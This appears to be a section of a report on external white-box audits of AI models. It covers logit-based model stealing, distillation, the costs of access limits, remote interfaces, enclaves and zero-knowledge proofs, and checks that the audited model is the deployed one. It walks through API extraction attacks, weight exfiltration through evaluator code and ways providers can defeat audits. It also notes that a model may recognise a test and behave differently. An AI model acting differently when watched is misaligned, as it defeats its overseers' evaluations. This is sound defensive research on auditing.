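| D | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 5 |
| E | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 10 |

An outsider who sees only the logits can still find that each logit for prompt 3 is twice the corresponding logit for prompt 2 minus the one for prompt 1. The column for a fourth prompt would also be a mixture of the first two columns, because a hidden vector with two entries can vary in only two independent ways. The smallest number of columns whose mixtures give all the others is called the rank. Here the rank is 2, the same as the width of the hidden vector.

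For a real model, the outsider collects the logits for n prompts as the columns of a matrix Q. If H is the matrix of the hidden vectors, then

Q = W × H, so rank(Q) ≤ d.

With enough varied prompts, the rank equals the width d, unless W has redundant columns. The outsider can therefore find the width by adding prompts until the rank stops rising. Log-probabilities work just as well as logits, because the differences between tokens are the same in both.

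Carlini, Paleka and colleagues turned this into a practical attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). Real outputs contain small rounding errors, so they looked for the point where the variation between columns drops sharply, instead of looking for exact mixtures. For five of six open models, their estimate was within one of the true width. For GPT-2 Small, the sixth, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

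Commercial APIs did not return every logit, but some returned the five highest log-probabilities and let customers add a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens. The researchers raised four unlikely tokens at a time into the top five, read their log-probabilities alongside that of the most likely token, and subtracted the amount they had added. They needed values for only slightly more tokens than the model's width. For a width of 2,048, that means about 2,048 tokens for each of 2,048 prompts, or roughly a million queries at four tokens per query. This cost about $2 because short queries to small models were so cheap.

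With OpenAI's permission, they attacked five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths. The copied layers were almost exact, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. That change can't be determined from outputs alone, because two models with different W can give identical logits if their hidden vectors differ in a way that compensates.

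OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing the option to adjust logits, or banning its use in the same query as log-probabilities, because combining the two made the attack ten times cheaper. Removing log-probabilities alone would not have stopped the attack, because an attacker could still recover each logit in about four queries by adjusting logits and watching which token ranked highest.

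The attack recovered one layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to extend it to the layers below. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that outputs can also reveal a narrow bottleneck one layer deeper, which cannot be detected from the rank alone. This is still far less than would be needed to copy a model.

An evaluator with deeper access would not need the attack. Anyone who can read the activations just before the last layer can count them to get the width, and if they also receive the logits, they can work out W exactly. In the toy model, token C has logits of 3 and 4 when the hidden vectors are (1, 2) and (3, 1), so its row of W must be (1, 1). As with the scan attack on the DES chip, the two functions together reveal more than either does alone. A developer that offers both should assume the evaluator knows the last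 layer, and protect it by contract.

### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can copy a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls this a legitimate and widely used method, which companies apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. But Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, against its terms of service.

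Raw chains of thought are especially valuable for distillation. Suppose the answer to a hard maths problem is 42. A student model trained on the bare answer has one or two tokens to imitate and learns little about how to solve the next problem. A chain of thought of 2,000 tokens gives it 2,000 tokens to imitate, and they show which steps to try and how to recover from a mistake. Log-probabilities also give the student more to learn from, because they show the probability the teacher model assigned to every alternative token.

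Reasoning text is worth protecting even when the answers are public. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that a flaw in how OpenAI compacts conversations let researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

Distillation does not always take millions of queries. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They translated these to make 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models.

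In September 2026, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). They list the extraction of chains of thought among the advanced tactics and describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. Their advisory contains at least one error, since its list of models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in September 2025.

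A US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes the White House adviser Michael Kratsios as saying that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, which leaves open whether they do. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, many American companies have distilled Chinese models too. Training the same model with and without the American answers would help show how much distillation contributes, but the companies best placed to do this have little reason to publish the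 result. Distillation probably matters a good deal, since companies go to such trouble to do it, but that doesn't show it is the main cause.

How the copying happened matters more for an audit interface. The agencies' summary lists only commercial routes: ordinary APIs, cloud providers, resellers, proxies that hide a user's location, and premium subscriptions shared between developers.

### What each limit costs the evaluator

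Developers can limit leaks by restricting what the interface returns or by controlling who uses it. Each limit also makes some tests harder.

| Limit | Main protection | Cost to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Query budget | Makes bulk copying impossible | Misses rare behaviour |
| Rounding | Hides the fine differences that reveal architecture | Less precise probabilities |
| Aggregate results only | Keeps activations and individual outputs private | Errors and surprises are harder to spot |
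| Vetting | Keeps out likely thieves and careless handlers | Delay, and exclusion of some capable testers |
| Logging | Helps the developer detect and trace misuse | The developer can see the tests |
| Expiring credentials | Stops the use of forgotten accounts | No later retests without new permission |

A query budget works well against copying on the scale Anthropic described, which involved 16 million exchanges. An evaluator looking for a one-in-10,000 behaviour needs 30,000 queries, less than a five-hundredth of that number. But the Shanghai project used only a sixth as many answers from o1, and a few thousand complete lists of log-probabilities would reveal a model's width. A budget tight enough to prevent those leaks would rule out many useful tests.

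Mild rounding has little effect on an evaluator's measurements. If the interface rounds log-probabilities to two decimal places, each token's probability is off by at most 0.5%, and that of a 20-token answer by at most about 10%. Rounding to whole numbers could make the same answer look 22,000 times more or less likely than it is. But mild rounding may not protect much, since Carlini and colleagues' method worked on models that used 16-bit numbers, which are already fairly coarse. They suggest adding random noise as another defence but warn that it could make a model less useful.

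Aggregate results reveal much less. A probe's accuracy to the nearest 0.1%, for example, is one of about 1,000 possible values, while the activations behind it may run to millions of numbers. But aggregates can still leak when they overlap. Someone who gets the average of an activation over 100 prompts, and then over 99 of the same prompts, can calculate its value for the missing one:

x = 100 × (average over 100) − 99 × (average over 99)

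The interface would need to refuse such pairs of requests or add noise to the averages. The evaluator also has to trust software that it cannot check against the raw numbers, so the developer should first let the evaluator try the software on a public model.

The controls on people have less obvious drawbacks. Hurel and colleagues recommend security screening, an assessment of the evaluator's own security, and a review of its query patterns. A university group may lack the staff to pass such an assessment. The developer can also see from the query logs which weaknesses the evaluator suspects, and it could fix the model's responses to the tested examples before the report comes out without fixing the underlying fault. Giving the detailed logs to a third party, who would open them only if there were signs of misuse, would reduce this problem.

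Contracts can also interfere with testing. Hurel and colleagues propose a strict ban on "distillation-style" data logging during the evaluation. A broad version of this ban could stop evaluators from keeping the transcripts that prove their findings. A narrower clause could let evaluators store transcripts securely for a fixed period but forbid them from training any model on the data. Credentials could also expire after an agreed retest instead of on the last day of the first round.

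Some defences against distillation would invalidate an audit. The US agencies advise companies to watch for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to alter responses subtly when they suspect distillation. An evaluator with ten days to test a model would look much like such an account. If the developer's software then degraded the answers, the evaluator would report on a model that normal users don't see. A developer should therefore exempt audit accounts from altered responses and confirm this in writing.

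### When secrecy justifies refusing access

Refusing an evaluator access is fair only if the evaluator would add a risk that paying customers do not already pose. An evaluator who sends ordinary queries to a released model adds very little risk, because customers can already collect answers and search for jailbreaks, and some do so through thousands of false accounts. Hurel and colleagues rate the jailbreak risk from queries as High, but that risk exists whether or not the developer admits an evaluator. A vetted evaluator is also easier to hold responsible, because the developer knows who it is and can cancel its access.

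Testing an unreleased model adds more risk, because customers don't have access to it yet. But much of that added risk lasts only until the release, and a query budget, vetting and logs can reduce it until then. The developer has a better case for caution with things customers never get, such as raw chains of thought, filter scores, helpful-only versions, gradients and details of the training data. It can reasonably require stricter vetting and narrower permissions for these, but it has less reason to refuse access altogether, especially when a release decision depends on the test result.

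A developer's refusal is most reasonable when an evaluator wants its own copy of the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of LLaMA, a language model it was developing. According to Hurel and colleagues, Meta did not restrict access to the underlying software and model, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta had no technical way to stop recipients from making more copies. If they had used the model through an interface instead, Meta could have kept the weights and closed their accounts.

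Hurel and colleagues illustrate their seven risks with several incidents, and only the LLaMA leak began with access for outside researchers. The others include suspected distillation through OpenAI's ordinary API, a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets, and a contractor that left a folder open to the public. These incidents suggest that leaks have come more often from customers, staff and suppliers than from outside researchers. But they are weak evidence that deep access for evaluators is safe, because few evaluators have had it and companies disclose few incidents.

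Activations and gradients are the hardest data to share safely, because evaluators need them for some tests but customers never see them. A developer could return only aggregates of these values, or run the evaluator's test inside a secure enclave so the raw values never leave it. If such methods work on large models, the developer can no longer cite secrecy alone as a reason to refuse access.

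## Running white-box tests without handing over the model

A developer can protect its weights by keeping them on its own computers and running the evaluator's tests there. But the evaluator then has to hand over its tests, which are often secret too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the problem of mutual privacy. They define it with sets. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it needs from the other party, with M for the developer (the model's owner) and E for the evaluator. The problem exists when

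P(M) ∩ R(E) ≠ ∅ and P(E) ∩ R(M) ≠ ∅

Each side needs something the other wants to hide. The evaluator needs activations, for example, while the developer needs to know that the evaluator is following the agreed rules, which may require seeing the tests.

Evaluators hide their tests partly because a model that has seen the questions in training may score well from memory. For this reason, OpenAI's o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of questions from ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and never on the fully private set. Tests about weapons or hacking may also contain dangerous information. The test method can be worth hiding too, because Volkswagen's cars recognised the official emissions test from clues such as speed and the position of the steering wheel, and changed how they ran. An AI developer would not need such clues, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls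 the model throughout. Some developers promise certain customers not to store their data, but an evaluator cannot verify this.

Keeping an evaluator's methods secret from the developer can limit what the tests find. After ARC (now METR) tested an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped ARC find more if it had known more about ARC's method. Bucknall and colleagues respond that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information. Evaluators would then waste some time rediscovering what the developer knows, but they would stay independent.

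### Why the test should travel to the model

The obvious way to keep a test private is for the developer to send out activations, which the evaluator can analyse at home. Apart from what this would leak, there are too many of them. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, at two bytes per number, produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB, for every token. A million tokens give about 1.3 TB. Over a 60 MB/s connection, the download would take six hours. A test with 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would take two and a half days, and this counts only one list of numbers per layer, when evaluators may want several.

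Activation traffic can overwhelm even the link between a graphics chip and its host computer's memory. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, built a fast system for exporting activations and tried to overload it. Runs took 13% to 32% longer with a small set of reading points, and roughly seven to eight times as long with all 325 switched on.

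If the evaluator's program runs on the same servers as the model, very little data has to leave them. A probe that reads one layer and returns a two-byte score for each token sends back 2 MB for a million tokens. The full activations would be about 650,000 times larger.

### A remote interface that runs the evaluator's code

The best-developed system of this kind consists of NNsight, a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service for researchers. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe how they work together:

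1. The evaluator's computer downloads an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no weights.
2. The evaluator writes a test in ordinary Python. NNsight records the operations, and the places in the model where they apply, in an "intervention graph".
3. The evaluator's computer sends the graph to a server that already has the model loaded.
4. The server runs the model and carries out the recorded operations at the right moments.
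5. The server returns only the values that the evaluator marked for saving.

In one example, the evaluator gives the model two unfinished sentences, one about the city where the Colosseum stands and the other about the city where the Louvre stands. The test copies the activations for "Colosseum" at one layer into the Louvre sentence, and the model then completes the Louvre sentence with "Rome". The copying takes one line of code, and the evaluator needs to receive only the model's final scores.

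NNsight can also compute gradients, train probes and train small additions to a model, so it covers most of the operations that evaluators ask for. NDIF serves only models with public weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same service for closed models, and an internal system at Anthropic provides some evidence for this. By 2021, the system, called Garçon, let Anthropic's researchers inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster. But Garçon ran whatever code a researcher sent, so users could not safely share one running model and each needed a separate copy.

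In this design the developer holds the weights and receives the test, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to keep the test and to return honest results. The developer would also have to reveal the model's architecture in the outline from the first step. It could probably rename the parts, but the evaluator would still learn the model's width from the activations.

### What remote access costs in speed

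The network adds a fairly constant delay, so it matters less for big models. In 2024, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples. With Llama-3.1-70B (70 billion weights), it took 1.99 seconds on a local machine and 2.37 seconds remotely through NDIF, or 19% longer. With the 8-billion version, the remote run took three times as long as the local one. Remote users also avoid loading the model, which took 44 seconds locally for the 70-billion version. The team also ran a pilot with a 405-billion model.

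A small institution can run such a service. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *eDIF*, set up a European version with eight graphics chips at a university in Ansbach, Germany. In May and June 2025, 16 researchers used it on models of up to 70 billion weights. It handled more than 700 requests on its busiest day. Users complained of occasional freezes and, as expected from the arithmetic above, slow downloads of activations.

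Commercial servers are harder to combine with this kind of testing. They record a whole sequence of graphics-chip operations once, then replay it at high speed. Python code that interrupts the sequence forces the server to start each operation separately. Yu and colleagues found that NNsight added an average of 39% to the running time of models with 4 to 14 billion weights when it read one point per layer, and 62% when it read seven. Their own system added between 0.4% and 6.8%. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) reported a 154% longer delay per token with NNsight than with a commercial-style server when changing a single layer of a model with 8 billion weights.

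OrigaMI avoids most of this by building the tests into the recorded sequence. Users specify whether a test reads or writes, at which layers, at which of eight kinds of location within a layer, and under what condition. Blum and colleagues found this scheme sufficient for all 20 published methods they surveyed. Across nine tests on models of up to 123 billion weights, the tests reduced the server's output by 1.8% on average. Heavier tools reduced it more, with sparse autoencoders on five layers cutting output by up to 30%. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports reading and steering activations at normal speed on models of up to 70 billion weights.

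All these low figures come from the people who built the systems. Low overhead matters most to a company that wants to run such tools on live traffic. An audit handles far less text than a public product, so a developer could give it a separate copy of the model and accept even NNsight's slowdown. A stronger reason to build the tools into the normal server is that the evaluator then tests the software that users get. Even so, taking measurements can slightly change the model's output. Yu and colleagues found that reading at most points left the output identical to the last bit, but reading at a few changed the rounding.

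The fast systems also do less. OrigaMI works only while a model is answering, so it offers no gradients or training. It does not strictly separate the memory of tests running at the same time or fully check the code users supply. Blum and colleagues say a production system would need both protections.

### How test code can carry the weights out

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers protects them only if the evaluator's code can't return them as results. NDIF protects its shared model from damage by giving users a copy of the parameters to work with, but the developer of a closed model would also need to keep that copy from being stolen.

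Blocking direct access to the weights would not be enough to keep them secret. Many parts of a model, including the last layer, multiply their inputs x by a table of weights W, and an evaluator who can choose x and read the output can copy W column by column. The output is the first column of W when x = (1, 0, 0, …), the second when x = (0, 1, 0, …), and so on. An evaluator could copy a table with 8,192 columns in one run by using a prompt of 8,192 tokens and requesting a different column at each position. Each request looks like an ordinary experiment on activations. OrigaMI's short menu of locations includes the inputs and outputs of individual weight tables, so a fixed list of operations protects the weights only if someone has chosen the list to prevent this kind of copying.

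The size of the results is easier to control. A 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight takes up about 140 GB. Copying it would take 39 minutes at 60 MB/s, but more than 380 years if results were capped at 1 MB a day. A cap therefore protects the full weights very well. It does much less for small secrets such as the system prompt or the number of layers, which need the query limits and output filters described in the previous section.

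Developers could instead read every test before running it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that one earlier proposal, a "flexible query API", requires this. Such a review ends the evaluator's privacy, and it may miss a program that hides data in the last few digits of a genuine measurement. A neutral intermediary could read the code on the developer's behalf. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a third party that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know, though they expect developers to resist giving up control.

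### A secure room at the developer

The oldest solution is to invite the evaluator in. Brundage and colleagues define a clean room as a physically or logically isolated environment for analysing sensitive information. A visit to a physical one might go like this:

1. Both sides agree in writing which results may leave.
2. The evaluator's staff bring their tests to the developer's site and work on computers with no outside connection.
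3. They run whatever they like, including tests that read the weights directly.
4. Someone checks their notes and results before they go.

Because the developer keeps the weights and supplies the computers, the evaluator again has to trust it not to copy the tests. A "clean team" could reduce this problem. Brundage and colleagues use the term for people who may see confidential information but take no part in their organisation's competitive decisions. If such a team supervised the visit and checked the results, the people who train the model would not need to see the tests. The visitors could not memorise the model's billions of weights, but the developer in turn has to trust them not to reveal details they can remember, such as an unusual design feature.

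In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site evaluation to every remote method but consider it unfeasible for now. Governments may see foreign inspectors as spies, and AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency to send neutral ones. This is a good objection to compulsory inspections across borders, but a much weaker one when a developer invites an evaluator from its own country. Tlaie and Farrell recommend voluntary visits in the meantime.

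Tests in a room run at full speed on a model of any size, but they take up a lot of people's time. Four evaluators who stay for the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues recommend would together spend 80 working days away from their office on one model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argues that routine scrutiny needs technical systems that can serve many evaluators, but a room with a few desks can't serve many.

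### Secure enclaves

An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so the machine's owner cannot read what happens inside. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software the enclave has loaded, which is called remote attestation. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) builds an audit on these two features. The audit also relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if even one bit of a file changes.

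1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test code and the test questions.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the enclave has the private key that opens it.
3. The chip signs the hash of the software together with the public key. The developer and the evaluator check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published software.
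4. The developer encrypts the model for the enclave, and the evaluator does the same with the test.
5. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test in a sandbox (a closed-off area that the code can't reach out of) and produces a single overall result.
6. The chip signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, code and questions to the result, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

The developer and the auditor don't see each other's secrets, and they don't have to trust each other to run the test honestly, but they both have to trust the company that made the chip.

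The prototype was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's enclaves, which run on ordinary processors, and had to compress Llama-3.1-8B to four bits per weight to save memory. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip. At those speeds, a test that generates a million tokens would take more than six days instead of 83 minutes. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without one, and $0.12 on the graphics chip. The enclave alone made the test 2.2 times as expensive, and the complete set-up cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. (The researchers' headline figure of 21.7 times leaves out the cost of the enclave.) The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the original, so the prototype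 tested a somewhat different model.

Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues estimate that these could reduce the overhead to about five times, though they had not tested this. They also noted in 2025 that such an enclave could not span the several chips that the largest models need.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes privacy software, has worked with secure enclaves on graphics chips since 2024. Its report *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a first pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute on an Nvidia H100 chip. The pilot was a test run with no secrets to protect, because it used GPT-2 and public biology questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the set-up also revealed the model's architecture to the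 evaluator.

The first test with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it was testing a Gemini Flash Lite model, one of its smaller commercial models, against confidential benchmarks. Its partners were OpenMined, the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the auditing organisation AVERI and the benchmark developer MLCommons. *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, from the US government agency NIST, announces joint research on methods that keep models and tests confidential.

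These projects all ran benchmarks, which need only questions and answers. An enclave could also run white-box tests, since it executes whatever code the two sides load, but the projects did not demonstrate this. The design also suits white-box tests poorly, because a single number per run rarely explains a surprising result. If the enclave returned more, the developer would want to inspect the code for hidden copying, but the enclave was meant to keep that code private. Schnabl and colleagues solve this problem by having a regulator agree to the code beforehand, which means relying on a trusted third party again.

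Enclaves also have security flaws. Researchers have extracted secrets through side channels, such as small differences in timing, and by tricking a processor into treating two memory addresses as one. The developer or its cloud provider normally physically holds the machine, which makes some attacks easier. Repeating the audit on chips from several makers would help protect against a forged result, because a doubter could rely on whichever maker they trust. But it would also make leaks more likely, since breaking one enclave is enough to expose the model and the test.

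### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing why. In an audit, the statement would be that a certain model gave certain outputs:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights. Like a hash, it fixes them without disclosing them.
2. The evaluator sends the test inputs, and both sides agree on the exact computation.
3. The developer runs the computation and produces a proof that weights matching the commitment lead to these outputs.
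4. The evaluator's software checks the proof.

To make the proof, software rewrites every step of the computation as an equation. It then encodes the equations so that one false step would cause errors almost everywhere. The evaluator's software can therefore catch a false result by checking a few random places. The proof could cover an ordinary answer or, in principle, a probe's accuracy. The evaluator does not have to trust the developer's word or a chip maker's hardware.

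These proofs require a lot of computation. A standard 70-billion-parameter model performs about 70 billion multiplications for each token, and the proof has to cover all of them. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such system as orders of magnitude slower than their own enclave method, which was itself slow. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how these proofs would scale to the most advanced language models.

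Proofs also do little to protect the evaluator's privacy. Bucknall and colleagues note that two leading proposals let the developer see the entire audit. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, could hide the test questions, but Tlaie and Farrell consider it far from ready for modern language models.

Proving only a sample of the answers would take much less computation. Suppose the developer commits to its answers to 10,000 questions, and the evaluator then picks 30 at random and demands proofs for those. If the developer had faked a tenth of the answers, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Even slow proofs might be practical when only 30 are needed.

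### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Operations supported | Who has to trust whom | Overhead | Largest model demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface with flexible code (NNsight and NDIF) | Reading and changing activations, gradients, some training | The evaluator trusts the developer with the test and the result; the developer relies on its limits on code and outputs | 19% for remote use (70 billion weights, 2024); 39% to 154% against normal servers (4 to 14 billion, 2026) | 405 billion weights, in a pilot |
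| Remote interface built into the server (OrigaMI) | Reading and changing activations | The same | 1.8% on average, up to 30% with heavy tools (2026) | 123 billion weights |
| Secure room | All, including reading the weights | The evaluator trusts the developer with the test; the developer trusts its visitors | None in computing; travel and staff time | No technical limit |
| Secure enclave | Benchmarks so far, other code in principle | Both trust the chip maker, and whoever approves the code | About 48 times the cost of a graphics chip (8 billion weights, 2025) | 8 billion weights (2025); a Gemini Flash Lite model (2026) |
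| Zero-knowledge proof | Any computation fixed in advance | The evaluator trusts nobody about the result, but the developer sees the test | Orders of magnitude | Unproven on the most advanced models as of 2025 |

For most white-box work, a remote interface looks like the best choice today. It already runs on very large models at a tolerable speed, and a cap on the results prevents the worst loss. Its weak point is the evaluator's privacy, but this matters less because many white-box tests do not depend on secret questions. A probe for deception still works after the developer has read its code, unless the developer trains the model against it. Evaluators could run their secret benchmarks in an enclave, where they need only a single score, and ask for a room when explaining a result from the remote interface requires the full weights.

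## Checking that the audited model is the deployed one

Even a thorough audit may not describe the system people use. This can happen in three ways, and each needs its own check. The developer may serve users a different model from the one it opened for the audit. It may serve the same model with different filters, instructions or tools. Or the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

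### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Regulators test a car's emissions on a dynamometer, which holds the car in place while its wheels turn. The driver follows a published speed profile, and the main American one lasts 1,877 seconds. Contag, Li and colleagues explain in *How They Did It* that a fixed, public test is transparent and fair, but also lets the manufacturer know exactly what a test looks like.

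Volkswagen sold cars with software that detected official emissions tests. Autocar's *VW emissions scandal* quotes the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on this software "switch", which tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the engine used settings that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration" and met the limits. Otherwise it used a "road calibration", and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement from California's air regulator, CARB. About 482,000 cars in the United States were affected.

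The official test could not reveal this, because the cars passed it. Researchers at West Virginia University and a nonprofit raised concerns, and Volkswagen confessed after regulators demanded an explanation. Contag and colleagues later wrote a program to search 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406.

The EPA changed its testing within days of the Volkswagen scandal. *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), a letter to manufacturers, warned them to expect extra tests under any conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use, and reminded them that they must supply production vehicles on request. AI evaluators can likewise vary their tests and test the product that customers get. Searching the software is harder for them, because while somebody wrote the code for Volkswagen's switch, a language model can learn to recognise tests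 without anyone intending it, and its weights contain no readable code for doing so.

### When the developer tests one model and releases another

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick earned its best-known score with a version that the public could not download. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the tested version to appeal to human voters. That version gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reproduces a user's post that put the released version in 32nd place.

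Meta had partly disclosed the difference in its announcement, which Willison also quotes, by crediting the score to an "experimental chat version". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that LMArena did not expressly forbid customised models. LMArena then tightened its rules.

Meta also had many chances to get a good score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private Meta models on LMArena's overall leaderboard and 16 more on its leaderboard for images. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. An audit report should therefore state exactly which version the evaluator tested and how many others the developer tried.

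### How to tell whether two services run the same model

An evaluator can't check that two services run the same model by comparing their answers word for word, because language models pick tokens partly at random. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that even with the randomness switched off, commercial services' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. Different chips and software round numbers differently, which can change the answer. Asking the model for its name doesn't work either, since a system prompt can tell it to give a different one.

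Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the two sets of answers statistically:

1. The auditor picks some prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the service, with the same settings.
3. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token. It does this for pairs from the trusted copy, pairs from the service, and mixed pairs.
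4. The program combines the three average similarities, S, into one number:

D = S(trusted, trusted) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(trusted, service)

5. The program shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two sources differ.

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service match at 14, and pairs with one answer from each match at 10. Then D = 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sources ran the same model, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

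In simulations, the test detected models with compressed weights or a hidden watermark in their text at a median rate of 77.4%. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services running four of Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per service. It flagged 11 of them, some of which differed from Meta's weights as much as an entirely different model would.

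Those results are two years old, and the differences they show do not prove fraud. A provider may have compressed the weights to save money or set up the sampling incorrectly. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed, though the team did not share the results with any provider before publication.

### How providers can defeat these tests, and how the tests can be wrong

A dishonest provider can hide a substitution by making it in only some of the answers. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a model's answers with answers from a compressed version, Gao's test detected the change no better than chance. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model, much as Volkswagen's cars ran their full emissions controls only when they detected a test.

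One response is to make the test look like ordinary use. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send the service each natural-looking prompt only once. They then generate typically 100 answers to the same prompt on their own copy of the model and rank the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the ranks should spread out evenly over many prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) also uses one answer per prompt, but it calculates how probable that answer is under the claimed model instead of generating comparison answers.

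Both methods need a copy of the weights, which an outside evaluator of a closed model does not have. The evaluator can instead record the model's behaviour during the audit and compare it with the public service later. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this by repeatedly requesting a single token and averaging the log-probabilities returned with it. This detected one step of fine-tuning at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. An evaluator could take such a baseline on the last day of an audit and repeat the check every day after release, but many public APIs do not return the log-probabilities it requires.

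The newest work shows that these tests can also wrongly flag honest providers. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied code-writing services, whose providers may legitimately change the system prompt or switch off the model's reasoning mode. Gao's and Zhu's tests both rejected every honest service that had switched reasoning off. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the wrong answers it reliably repeats, and it allows for normal variation. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, it still wrongly flagged honest services in 67.5% of audits under one reasoning setting.

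Collecting more data made the false accusations more common, because the test was correctly detecting a difference that did not matter. Loosening the threshold did not help either, because some legitimate changes altered the model's behaviour more than harmful edits, such as one that removed its refusals, did.

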